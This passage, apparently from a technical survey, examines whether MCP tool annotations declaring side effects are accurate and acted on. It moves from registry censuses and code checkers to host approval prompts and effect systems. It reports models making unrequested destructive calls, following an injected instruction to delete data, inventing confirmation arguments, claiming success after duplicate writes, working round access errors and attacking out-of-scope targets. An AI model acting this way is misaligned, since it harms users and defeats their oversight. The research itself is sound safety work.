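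Trofimov and Novikov counted how often developers fill in the four fields. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026. About half of its 18,688 distinct servers had no online address and would have required installing and running somebody's code, so the researchers left them out. They sent a `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234, without logging in or calling any tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

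At first the results look encouraging, since only 26.0% of the tools had no annotations. But one publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of them, or 45.0%, and filled in all four fields every time. Removing that publisher changes most of the figures:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without pipeworx-io |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four fields filled in | 61.7% | 30.3% |
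| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` filled in where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| `destructiveHint: true` where it applies | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Trofimov and Novikov call the combination in the third row the publisher's template. Its values may well be accurate, but they are weak evidence that anyone considered each tool separately.

`destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of all tools, mostly alongside `readOnlyHint: true`, where it has no meaning because a read-only tool can't destroy anything. Only 12.9% of all tools set it where it applies, including 3.1% that it marks as destructive. The share of tools that can destroy something may be much higher, because the default is true and the developer of a deletion tool can leave the field out to the same effect. The remaining 9.8% give a host more information, because their developers have declared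 that the tools make changes without destroying anything.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that the census left out. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 servers that users install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started properly offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

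This all-or-nothing pattern suggests that developers decide whether to annotate tools for a whole server at once, but they don't necessarily give every tool the same values. In the census, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least some annotations used more than one combination of values.

The gap between 26.0% and 58.8% has several possible causes. The largest is pipeworx-io. Removing it raises the census figure to 47.2% and narrows the gap to 11.6 percentage points. The studies also cover different kinds of server, and people who run online services may annotate more often than people who publish packages.

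Chance could account for much of the remaining gap. Each server in Afsar's sample annotated either all of its tools or none, so the 2,766 tools reflect only 194 independent decisions, and the decisions for servers with more tools affect the percentage far more. The largest server had 300 tools, nearly 11% of the sample. If its developer had made the opposite choice about annotations, the 58.8% figure would have changed by almost the entire gap.

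Annotations were more common in a sample chosen by reputation. When Afsar applied the same method to 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 16 started, and only 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations. A host that connects mainly to well-known servers may therefore receive more annotations than the random sample suggests, while one that accepts any package from the registry will often have to rely on the defaults.

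## Whether the declarations are true

The registry census by Trofimov and Novikov counted annotations without comparing them with the tools' code, so it can't show how many are accurate.

Shi and colleagues, at Fudan University, did read the code, though they compared it with plain-language descriptions and not with annotations. They call a tool inconsistent if it meets either of two conditions, where Φ stands for what the tool is for and Ψ for its effects on the world:

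- Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act: the tool does a different job from the one described.
- Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim: the tool has an effect that the description doesn't disclose.

The second condition is a breach of the bound A ⊆ D. The description of a tool's effects only has to cover every effect the code can have, whereas the description of its job has to match the code exactly, so a developer can get that one wrong by claiming too much.

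The team divides undeclared side effects into three kinds and illustrates each with a tool described as "Search local files by name". In state mutation, the tool also changes the folder's permissions so that anyone can alter its contents. In data leakage, it uploads the search term to a remote server. In resource overconsumption, it indexes the whole disk first. The metrics message from `write_file` breaks the general rule, but it counts as data leakage only if someone regards a tool's name and a text's length as sensitive.

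### Checking descriptions with a language model

The team's program, DCIChecker, first finds the tools in a server's source code by looking for four common ways of registering them in Python. For each tool, it then gathers the main function, the project's own functions called within three levels of it, and a list of calls to risky library functions, such as those that make web requests.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this bundle with the description twice. It answers whether the two are consistent for the direct prompt, and whether they are inconsistent for the reverse prompt. If both answers give the same label, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the model receives both lines of reasoning in a third prompt and decides.

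The opposed prompts are there because a model's answer depends heavily on how the question leans. The researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand and measured precision, the share of flagged tools that really were inconsistent, and recall, the share of inconsistent tools that the program flagged:

| Prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Reverse only | 78.8% | 100% |
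| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

With the direct prompt alone, the model missed more than half of the mismatches. The two prompts led to different labels for 153 of the 400 tools, and arbitration settled those cases.

Shi and colleagues ran the program on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It could compare 17,030 of the tools with a description, and it flagged 1,907, or 9.9% of all 19,200. The most common fault was a description of features that the code lacks. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 473, which is roughly 2.5% of all the tools.

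The 2.5% may be somewhat low, because the team counted each tool only under its main fault. A tool that lacks an advertised feature and also leaks data could be counted only for the missing feature. The risk is also spread unevenly, with 60% of the flagged tools coming from just 183 servers, each with three or more inconsistent tools.

Some of the cases are serious. A tool described as converting a "local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" uploads the file to an outside service. Another, described as echoing a message, adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. A third submits orders to a financial exchange. According to the description given to the model, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits it immediately.

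Of these, the exchange tool is the closest example of a false declaration that a tool lacks a side effect, because its developer stated that it wouldn't act without approval. Most undeclared side effects are omissions. The 2.5% therefore measures how often developers leave effects out of descriptions, and is a poor guide to how often an explicit declaration such as "makes no network connections" would be false.

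### What the checker can miss or invent

The 97.5% figure overstates recall for the whole collection. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 hand-labelled tools, but only 11% of all the tools it compared. Among the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, the researchers found five that were inconsistent. At the same rate, the 15,123 unflagged tools in the collection would include about 380 inconsistent ones, and recall would be about 83%. Because this estimate is based on only five cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

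Even that figure covers only the tools that the program found. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of approval for destructive tools, tested a different automatic extractor against two people who read 40 code repositories. They listed 319 destructive tools, of which the extractor had found 188 and flagged 54. Developers had registered many of the missed tools through framework wrappers or generated them from tables. DCIChecker may do better, but it also depends on recognising how a developer registered each tool.

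Another gap is that DCIChecker doesn't read the code of outside libraries. If `write_file` sends its metrics with an ordinary web request, DCIChecker lists the request as a risky call. But if the developer uses an analytics library, the model has to infer what a function does from its name. A malicious developer could also plant comments in the code to mislead the model.

Relying on a plausible reading of code also causes false alarms. Eight of the 200 flagged tools that the Fudan team checked were consistent. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose security flaws in MCP tools and automatic checks to filter the proposals. Analysts tried 150 of the resulting reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, so about one in six was a false alarm. That rate doesn't apply to DCIChecker, because the reports concerned exploitable flaws rather than misdescriptions,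 but DCIChecker's reports can also be checked by running the tools.

### Inferring effects by running the tool

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, did this for the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of how well models call tools. The functions act on eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app, a trading account and a car. None of the function descriptions indicates to the model that a call deletes, sends or pays for something.

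The researchers compared the recorded state of a service before and after each function call. They took calls from the leaderboard's own solutions and from 4,388 logged conversations with models. They also called each function from a range of starting states, aiming for 20 successful calls. They classed a function as a write if any successful call changed the state and as a read otherwise, which gave 79 reads and 49 writes.

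They tested which writes were idempotent by repeating each call from the state the first call had left. Sixteen writes changed something the second time, including `cp`, which copies a file. `rm`, which deletes a file, was idempotent because the second call fails without changing anything. Neither result is obvious from the function's name, so a developer filling in `idempotentHint` from memory could easily get both wrong.

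The method would detect the new file if applied to `write_file`. It would detect that an old file had been emptied only if a test happened to use an existing file's path, and it would miss the metrics message unless the tester also watched the network. CAREFUL-Bench has the same limit. When a model calls `contact_customer_support`, nothing changes in the simulator, because it has no support staff.

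### Why a clean test proves little

A declaration that a tool "makes no network connections" covers every call, with any arguments and in any state of the computer. One observed connection refutes it, but a run with no connections shows only that the tool made none during that call.

Suppose a tool has a hidden effect in a random fraction p of its calls. The chance that n independent test calls all miss the effect is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 36% when p is 5% and n is 20. If 20 test calls show no effect, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the effect occurs in fewer than about 14% of calls.

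Even this weak conclusion assumes that the test calls resemble real ones. If `write_file` stored its metrics and sent them after every hundredth call, a fresh 20-call test would miss the message. A malicious developer could make a tool avoid forbidden side effects until a certain date, or for as long as it appears to be running in a test environment. The developer of a remote server can also replace the code after the test without telling anyone.

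Kovalenko and Redchych describe their idempotence results as evidence, not proof. Their least certain label is for a function that is meant to fetch the outside temperature but returns an error by design. They classed it as a read because 82 failed calls had changed nothing, but a working version might change something.

A single deletion during testing confirms a warning that a tool "may delete files" and refutes an assurance that it does not. No number of runs without a deletion can refute the warning or confirm the assurance. Testing is therefore a good way to catch false assurances, and registries could do it routinely. Confirming an assurance requires proving that none of the code can cause the effect, or preventing the effect from happening.

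### Disagreement over what is destructive

Some declarations are hard to check because people disagree about what they mean. Kovalenko and Redchych could tell which functions change something by comparing states, but not which changes are destructive. They defined a destructive write as one that reaches a third party or can't be undone, and listed four cases: deleting or overwriting data, contacting people, moving money and acting in the physical world. They and two Claude models then each labelled the functions without seeing the others' answers.

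Their agreement on the 49 writes was 0.75 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On three functions the humans disagreed with the models:

| Function | Point in dispute | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| `echo` | Is overwriting a file's contents deletion? | No | Yes |
| `rmdir` | Is removing an empty folder deletion? | Yes | No |
| `create_ticket` | Does filing a ticket reach other people? | No | Yes |

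One author was also the only annotator to mark six more functions as destructive. These included unfollowing someone on a social network, pressing a car's brake pedal, and moving a file, because the file disappears from its old location. One model's label for cancelling an order differed from those of the other three annotators.

The `echo` dispute also applies to `write_file`, which overwrites files too. Both humans decided that this wasn't destructive, although the paper's definition and MCP's explanation of `destructiveHint` both mention overwriting. A developer who set `destructiveHint: false` on such a tool would be making the same judgement as two researchers who study the subject.

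The researchers settled the disputes cautiously by calling a function destructive if any annotator had. This produced 24 destructive functions, though no single annotator had marked more than 21. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one author's labels and 201 by the final labels, but the ranking of models barely changed. Four annotators are too few to estimate how people in general would divide, especially when two are co-authors and two are models from one company. But the disputes are over ordinary actions, and *When Neither Side Confirms* reports similar disputes. In its audit of 60 tools, all five disagreements over destructiveness concerned actions that annotators judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

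A narrow statement such as "never removes or overwrites a file" avoids most of this trouble, because two people watching the same call would nearly always agree on whether it was true.

### False "no data collected" labels in app stores

App stores have already tried declarations of what software will not do on a large scale. Since December 2020, Apple has required each new or updated app to have a privacy label that lists the data the app collects. Developers fill in the labels themselves and can declare that an app collects no data. Koch, Wessels and colleagues were not aware of anyone checking the labels (*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, 2022).

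Researchers planted recognisable data on an iPhone, such as a made-up device name, and ran 1,687 apps for one minute each without touching the screen. At least 276 apps sent data that their labels didn't declare. Of the 168 apps labelled as collecting nothing, eight tried to send the phone's advertising identifier, which iOS had replaced with zeros. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) used a looser test and reports a far higher rate. Of the 22.2% of its 1,685 apps that claimed to collect no data, 68.6% contacted a known tracking company's domain when first opened.

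Both figures only approximate the rate of false labels. The one-minute test gives a lower bound because it missed anything sent later or in disguised form. But Apple counts data as collected only if someone keeps it longer than it takes to answer the request, so an app can contact a tracker without breaking its label. Still, researchers have found the problem with different methods and in different stores. *Lalaine* (2022) found that 3,423 of 5,102 fully tested iOS apps didn't comply with their labels. For Android, *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices.

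These rates are many times the 2.5% for undeclared side effects in MCP tools, but the two are only loosely comparable because privacy labels cover dozens of kinds of data and many apps earn money from advertising. The causes are more instructive than the rates. *Goodbye Tracking?* points out that developers often don't know what the outside libraries in their apps do with data. The developer of `write_file` could be in the same position after adding a library that reports usage.

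Requiring developers to declare something seems to be another cause of inaccurate declarations. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) followed over 1.6 million apps for more than a year and found that 41.8% of those with labels had one saying they collected no data. The study didn't test the apps, but it suggests that many developers chose that label because they had to choose something. Developers almost never revised a label after setting it.

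MCP's annotations are optional and default to the worst case, so a developer in a hurry can leave them out without misleading anyone. A registry that made the fields compulsory should accept "unknown" as an answer.

### What a wrong declaration costs

The damage from an inaccurate declaration depends on which way it is wrong. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested this with a program that sits between agents and their tools. Atomix groups the calls in a task, holds back effects that nobody can undo until the task is ready to finish, and reverses the others if the task fails. To do so, it relies on a developer's declaration of each tool's scope, meaning the resources it touches, and of whether its effects are reversible. The researchers put errors into these declarations and ran 200 trials of each:

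| Error in the declaration | Consistency violations | Irreversible effects leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Scope too broad | 0 | 0 |
| Scope too narrow | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| No method given for undoing the effect | 0 | 35 |

A scope that is too narrow hides conflicts. If one agent cancels a customer's order while another changes its address, and a tool's scope leaves out the order, Atomix doesn't detect the conflict and lets both calls through. A wrong effect class can make Atomix run an action it should have held back. If the developer has declared an email reversible, Atomix sends it immediately and can't retrieve it if the task fails.

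The exact rates are specific to this experiment. A separate test used 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task behind each had failed or been abandoned. With misclassification, 300 were sent, compared with none under the correct class.

A broad scope is safe but slower, because Atomix makes calls wait for each other when they could have run together. With 64 agents working on unrelated resources, treating everything as one resource added about 2.4 seconds of waiting per task, while tracking resources separately added none.

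A declared scope that is too broad is still a true bound, since A ⊆ D holds, but one that is too narrow is false. A developer who is unsure whether a library contacts the network should therefore declare that it may. App developers' mistakes have mostly been omissions, which were present in 3,281 of the 3,423 non-compliant apps in *Lalaine*.

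## Whether models and applications act on the declarations

Even an accurate declaration prevents side effects only if a model or host application acts on it. A model receives the declaration as part of the tool's description, and might then choose a different tool or request confirmation from the user first. A host application can apply a rule based on the declaration, such as showing an approval prompt before any call that may delete data.

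### Adding effect hints to function descriptions

Kovalenko and Redchych tested eight models in CAREFUL-Bench, the project that inferred the effects of 128 functions by running them. The models worked through 800 conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard, in which a scripted user asks for things like deleting files or booking flights. They then repeated the conversations with `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` added to each function's description. The researchers changed nothing else and didn't tell the models to use the hints. Seven were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the eighth was Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

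The hints made no measurable difference. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for seven models and by a statistically insignificant 1.9 points for the eighth. Destructive calls that the user hadn't requested fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Haiku's total of these calls fell from 201 to 193, but its count rose from 24 to 37 in the basic conversations and fell from 67 to 40 in the longest ones, which looks like noise.

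The test is weaker because the hints covered only the 17 functions labelled destructive in an early round, while the scoring used the final 24. `mv`, which moves a file, therefore had no warning, even though unrequested calls to it were scored as destructive. In Haiku's run without hints, the seven functions added later account for 82 of the 201 calls. A large effect on the other 17 functions would probably still have been visible.

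The same project shows why the hints might be worth heeding. The leaderboard compares only the final state of each service with the correct one, so a model that deletes a file and then recreates it gets full marks. CAREFUL-Bench also fails a conversation if the model makes an unrequested destructive call or repeats a write that isn't idempotent. Under this rule, the leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, dropped from 77.0% to 62.5% on the basic conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dropped only from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it.

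Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost even more, 22 points, in conversations where the function it needed was missing. Models often called a destructive function in place of the missing one. A host that withholds a dangerous tool should therefore check what the model could use instead.

Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the models with a scripted user who answers when asked for permission. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call, and no model completed more than six of those with every destructive call confirmed. This standard is strict, because the user had already asked for the deletion or booking and nobody had told the models to ask again. The result means that a host can't count on these models to ask for confirmation, though it doesn't show that the unconfirmed calls did any damage.

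### Training models on declared effects

Small models might ignore effect hints because they haven't been trained to use them. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this with EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, tasks and a calendar. Each tool has an idempotence flag, a footprint and one of four effect types: pure (only computes a result), read, write (makes a change that can be corrected later) or destructive (makes a change that can't be undone). A program can use these declarations to check a recorded conversation for three faults without a human grader: a destructive call the user hadn't confirmed, a repeated write that isn't idempotent, and a change to data the model hadn't read first.

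The researchers fine-tuned small open models on examples of correct behaviour. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 53% to 99% on office tasks. It also reduced the model's unconfirmed destructive calls from 94 in 498 tasks to none.

They then moved the model to an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. Success rose from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds also rose, from 7 to 24. The model's instructions in both settings were to confirm any irreversible action. It had apparently learned to ask before calling particular office tools rather than before destructive calls in general, which is unsurprising because the training examples never included the effect types.

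So the researchers trained another version with the effects written into the tool descriptions. They also renamed the tools in a third of the office examples to stop the model from relying on names. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which was not a statistically significant change and was still well above the untrained model's 7. The researchers suspect they renamed too few tools.

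Training on examples of mistakes didn't help either. The team built 7,580 pairs, each with a correct next step and a specific mistake, such as deleting something without asking. None of the three training methods that used these pairs beat a control that continued training on only correct examples. In the shop, success fell by 12 to 21 points. One method cut unconfirmed destructive calls to 5, compared with 24 for the control, but lowered success by 16.6 points.

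These experiments leave many questions unanswered. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, the services were simulated, and CAREFUL-Bench excluded Anthropic's largest models because its budget was $100. Kovalenko and Redchych also did not test hints combined with an explicit instruction to follow them.

### Frontier models and explicit instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of larger models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of explicit instructions about when the model must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI placed the models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions that made mistakes likely. The table shows how often each model caused an outcome such as an unauthorised purchase, a data leak or a deletion.

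| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for all three GPT-5.6 models. For Sol, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% and destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. Astra, which OpenAI trained to follow such a policy, had little room to improve. Its rate of data leaks was about the same without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%).

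OpenAI's policy gave the models instructions, whereas the hints in CAREFUL-Bench only described the functions. The two could work well together, because "ask before any destructive call" is easier to follow if each tool's description states whether the tool is destructive. Neither experiment tested that combination.

The clearest evidence for stating a prohibition comes from UK AI Security Institute tests reported in the same system card. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out internet access. OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its coding agents, which tend to treat an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. The simulation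 may have affected the institute's results, since Astra's reasoning often suggested that the environment might not be real.

Other tests show that models follow some prohibitions much better than others. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured whether 32 models obeyed a restriction on tool use when it conflicted with another instruction. They complied 89.5% of the time when the restriction banned one named tool, 70.4% when it banned all but certain tools, and 53.2% when it banned all tools.

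This is awkward for bounds. Permitting only what is on a list is the safer rule for a program to enforce, but models seem to follow a specific ban more reliably. A host could check calls against the bound itself and give the model only the specific prohibitions that matter for the task. (The benchmark tested bans on calling tools rather than on their effects, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

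Models also seem to obey prohibitions less as conversations grow longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in 4,416 trials on models from seven companies, although the models kept following instructions to do something. Hosts usually put tool descriptions near the start of the model's input, so a declaration there could lose its effect in the same way during a long task. Models also have trouble following many rules at once. In *CCTU* (2026), where each task had an average of seven kinds of constraint, nine leading models broke at least some of them in more than half of cases. Most of these violations, however, involved limits on resources and responses, not forbidden actions.

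Newer models are better at respecting barriers. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model met an obstacle, such as an access-denied error, and should have stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

But missing information doesn't explain every harmful action. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, so better wording in a tool description would do little to prevent them.

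### Giving the model something to use

Models make better use of an interface when it gives them a way to avoid the side effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied what agents do when a write times out and may or may not have taken effect. When the agent could check by reading the data back, frontier models almost never repeated the write. When the first request was still in progress, so that checking revealed nothing, they caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

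Li then added an idempotency key to the tools. The agent attaches this label to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents used the keys when they had them. The server enforces the key, so the result depends much less on the model's judgement than it does with `idempotentHint: false`, which only warns that repeating a call may do harm.

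### What hosts do before a call

When a model doesn't ask for permission, the host's approval prompt may be a person's only chance to stop a call. *When Neither Side Confirms* examined 41 popular open-source hosts, including 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. AI coding agents read each host's source code to find out what happens before an ordinary MCP call under default settings. The researchers confirmed the main findings by running seven of the hosts.

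| Default behaviour | Hosts |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 |
| Prompts the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 |
| Asks a language model to classify the call | 1 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step include all 16 kits and 16 of the 25 applications. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is the one host that decides from annotations whether to prompt. It skips the prompt if a tool is marked as non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. VS Code, one of the seven hosts that prompt, also skips the prompt for read-only tools. But on 39 of the 41 hosts, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Those that prompted did so with or without the mark, and the others did not act on it.

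A server can also ask the user for confirmation through an MCP feature called elicitation, in which the host relays the server's question, but few servers do. The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation of their own. They found 168 tools that ask for confirmation by default, but 130 of these still run if the host can't relay the question. Of those, 30 run without confirmation, and the other 100 accept a confirmation argument that the model can fill in.

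Server and client developers each tend to assume that the other will ask the user for confirmation. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off confirmation by default because they reasoned that MCP clients already control destructive calls. Some clients do, but most of the hosts in the study don't.

The researchers paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and estimated that in 60.7% of pairs, the tool could run without a person approving the call. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the figure to 47.5%, though the researchers had to rely on documentation for those. The percentages are shares of tool-application pairs, not of calls, so they don't account for how widely each application is used.

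The researchers also tested prompt injection on four software kits that have no approval step. They gave the agent data containing a hidden instruction to delete an extra note. Four low-cost models carried out the deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and a fifth never did. In a third of the runs, the deletion tool was annotated as destructive, and all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. In the rest, the server required a confirmation argument, which the models supplied in 299 of 344 attempts.

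Stronger models resist such attacks better, but not completely. OpenAI's system card reports a separate set of injection attacks by Gray Swan, a security company. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Prompting unless a tool claims to be safe

*When Neither Side Confirms* estimates what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The middle column below shows the share of pairs in which a destructive tool runs without approval. The last column shows how often the user is prompted about a harmless tool that the study's automatic search had flagged as destructive. Both columns cover the 25 applications.

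| Default | Destructive, runs unapproved | Harmless, user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless annotations mark the tool as safe | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without confirmation | 0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' confirmation requests achieves little because so few servers send any. If every destructive tool refused to run without confirmation, 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal, since most hosts can't relay the request. The study suggests letting a host signal to the server that it obtains human approval, so that the server needs to refuse only when nobody has been asked.

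It works much better to prompt the user unless the developer has annotated the tool as read-only or non-destructive. This approach uses MCP's existing fields and matches its cautious defaults, since a tool without annotations triggers a prompt.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose annotations mark them as safe. The rule therefore protects users only as far as the annotations are true. If a fifth of destructive tools were wrongly marked as safe, roughly a fifth would run without approval. Including destructive tools that the automatic search missed already raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

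False assurances could also become more common if hosts adopted the rule. Developers now gain little by marking a tool as safe, because so few hosts act on the label. Under the rule, the label would remove a prompt that annoys users. Some developers would apply it carelessly, and others would apply it in good faith, because people disagree about whether overwriting a file is destructive. The host would then let `write_file` empty an existing file without asking the user.

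The study assumes honest servers. Hosts that followed MCP's requirement to distrust annotations from untrusted servers would have to prompt for every call to those servers. Hosts could also skip prompts only for tools marked read-only. This would catch destructive tools wrongly marked as non-destructive, but it would also add prompts.

### Approval fatigue

More prompts can make each one less effective. People who keep approving harmless calls may develop approval fatigue and stop reading the prompts, or choose "always allow" and never see another. The jump from 32.5% to 82.6% for harmless tools suggests that the rule would cause a good deal of this fatigue. Many simple lookup tools would trigger prompts because they have no annotations. *When Neither Side Confirms* doesn't measure whether people read the prompts, only whether the prompts appear.

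The user now gets a question in about 35% of the pairs of destructive tools and applications, and would get one in about 94% under the rule. If a question stops a harmful call only when the user reads it, and all pairs matter equally, then by a rough calculation the rule would stop more harmful calls than today's defaults unless fatigue made users read questions less than about 37% as often as they do now. That leaves a fair margin, but a user who has chosen "always allow" reads no questions.

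The rule would slightly reduce prompt fatigue for users of applications that now prompt before every call. They would see prompts for about 83% of the harmless tools in question instead of all of them. The reduction is small because developers have marked few of these tools as safe. Accurate annotations on the rest would remove most of the unnecessary prompts without removing any prompts for destructive calls.

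More detailed declarations could reduce prompts further. With a footprint and a preflight check, a host could skip the prompt when `write_file` creates a new file inside the project, and show it only for the tool's other calls.

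## Proving the absence of effects from source code

A host that skips approval prompts for tools declared harmless needs stronger evidence than the developer's declaration. Testing can't prove that a tool never contacts the network, but a program that analyzes the tool's source code sometimes can, by examining everything the code could do. The main technique is the effect system, which extends a programming language's types.

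A type describes the value that an expression produces, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Compilers check types before a program runs, so they can reject an attempt to multiply a file name by three. *Types and Effects* (Lucassen, 1987), an MIT thesis, proposed also giving every expression an effect, which describes the side effects the expression may have. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented the work to other language researchers.

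Flix, a language with a built-in effect system, writes the type after a colon and the effects after a backslash. These two examples come from Flix's *Effect System*:

```
1 + 2                   : Int32 \ {}
println("Hello World")  : Unit \ IO
```

The sum produces a whole number and has no effects. The second expression prints a message, so it has the effect `IO` (input and output). Its type is `Unit`, which means it returns nothing useful.

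Pure code has an empty effect set. A pure function can't access the file system or the network, and it always returns the same value for the same arguments. Flix's developers say one benefit is resistance to supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants harmful code in a library. If an update to a pure library function adds a network call, the function's effects change and the compiler reports a mismatch. However, purity doesn't limit time or memory, so a pure function can still run forever.

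### The metrics call in write_file

Suppose the developer of `write_file` uses a language like Flix, with an effect `Net` for network connections and an effect `FileWrite` for changes to files. The developer remembers only the file and declares the bound {FileWrite}:

```
def write_file(path, content): Unit \ {FileWrite} =
    send_metrics("write_file", length(content));
    write(path, content)
```

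The compiler already has the effects of the three functions that this code calls: {} for `length`, {Net} for `send_metrics` and {FileWrite} for `write`. It then works outwards from the smallest expression:

1. `length(content)` has the effects {}.
2. A call has the effects of the function plus those of computing its arguments, so the call to `send_metrics` has {Net} ∪ {} = {Net}.
3. `write(path, content)` has {FileWrite}.
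4. Two steps in a row have the effects of both, so the whole body has {Net} ∪ {FileWrite} = {Net, FileWrite}.
5. The inferred effects must lie within the declared ones. Since {Net, FileWrite} ⊄ {FileWrite}, the compiler rejects the function.

These steps follow the rules in *Qualified Types with Boolean Algebras* (Lee, Starup and colleagues, 2025), which formalises Flix's effect system. The developer can make the declaration accurate by removing the metrics call or by adding `Net` to the declaration.

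The result would be the same if `write_file` sent its metrics only on every hundredth call, which a test of 20 calls could easily miss. The compiler combines the effects of an `if` statement's condition and both branches, however rarely either branch runs. The result would also be the same if the metrics call were deep inside an analytics library, provided the library's functions carried effects too. The developer wouldn't need to know what the library did.

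Let I be the set of effects that the compiler infers for a call. An effect system is sound if the call's actual effects A always lie within I. The compiler also checks that I lies within the declared bound D. If the system is sound and the check passes, then A ⊆ D, so the declaration guarantees that the call has no effects outside D.

An effect system can prove that a tool makes no network connections far more easily than it can prove that the tool writes only the file at `path`. An effect such as `FileWrite` doesn't identify the file, because the path usually isn't known until the tool runs. Lucassen's effects do name regions, which are parts of the program's state, but a programmer can't list every path that a model might choose.

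### Why a sound checker rejects harmless tools

No checker can be right about every tool. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a tool opens a network connection. For any program P that only computes, we could build a tool that runs P and then opens a connection. This tool connects if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute (Rice's theorem).

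An effect system infers a set of effects that may be too large. If `write_file` contained a metrics call behind a setting that nobody could turn on, the tool would never contact the network, but the compiler would still infer `Net` and reject a declaration that forbids it. This error doesn't let a forbidden effect through, but the developer has to work around it.

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that always gives the right answer, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular tool. If a harmless tool fails the check, its developer can usually rewrite it. In this example, deleting the dead code would be enough.

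Some false rejections also come from the design of the type system rather than from Rice's theorem. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Flix rejected a program that put two harmless functions in the same queue because one read the current user and the other read the time. They changed the rules so that a new function can be treated as having more effects than it has, which lets both functions fit a common bound. This change removed all 47 workarounds for this problem from Flix's standard library.

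### Functions that take other functions

When a program passes functions around as values, a compiler can't always work out in advance which function will be called, so earlier methods could only approximate the program's effects. Lucassen had programmers declare effects at certain points. The compiler then only has to verify these declarations, which it can do exactly. Making the check easier is one reason to declare effects even where a machine will check them.

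Consider a helper that runs another function and tries again if it fails. Its effects depend on what it is given. If `retry` receives a function that deletes files, then `retry` deletes files. An effect variable, here `ef`, expresses this:

```
def retry(f: Unit -> a \ ef): a \ ef
```

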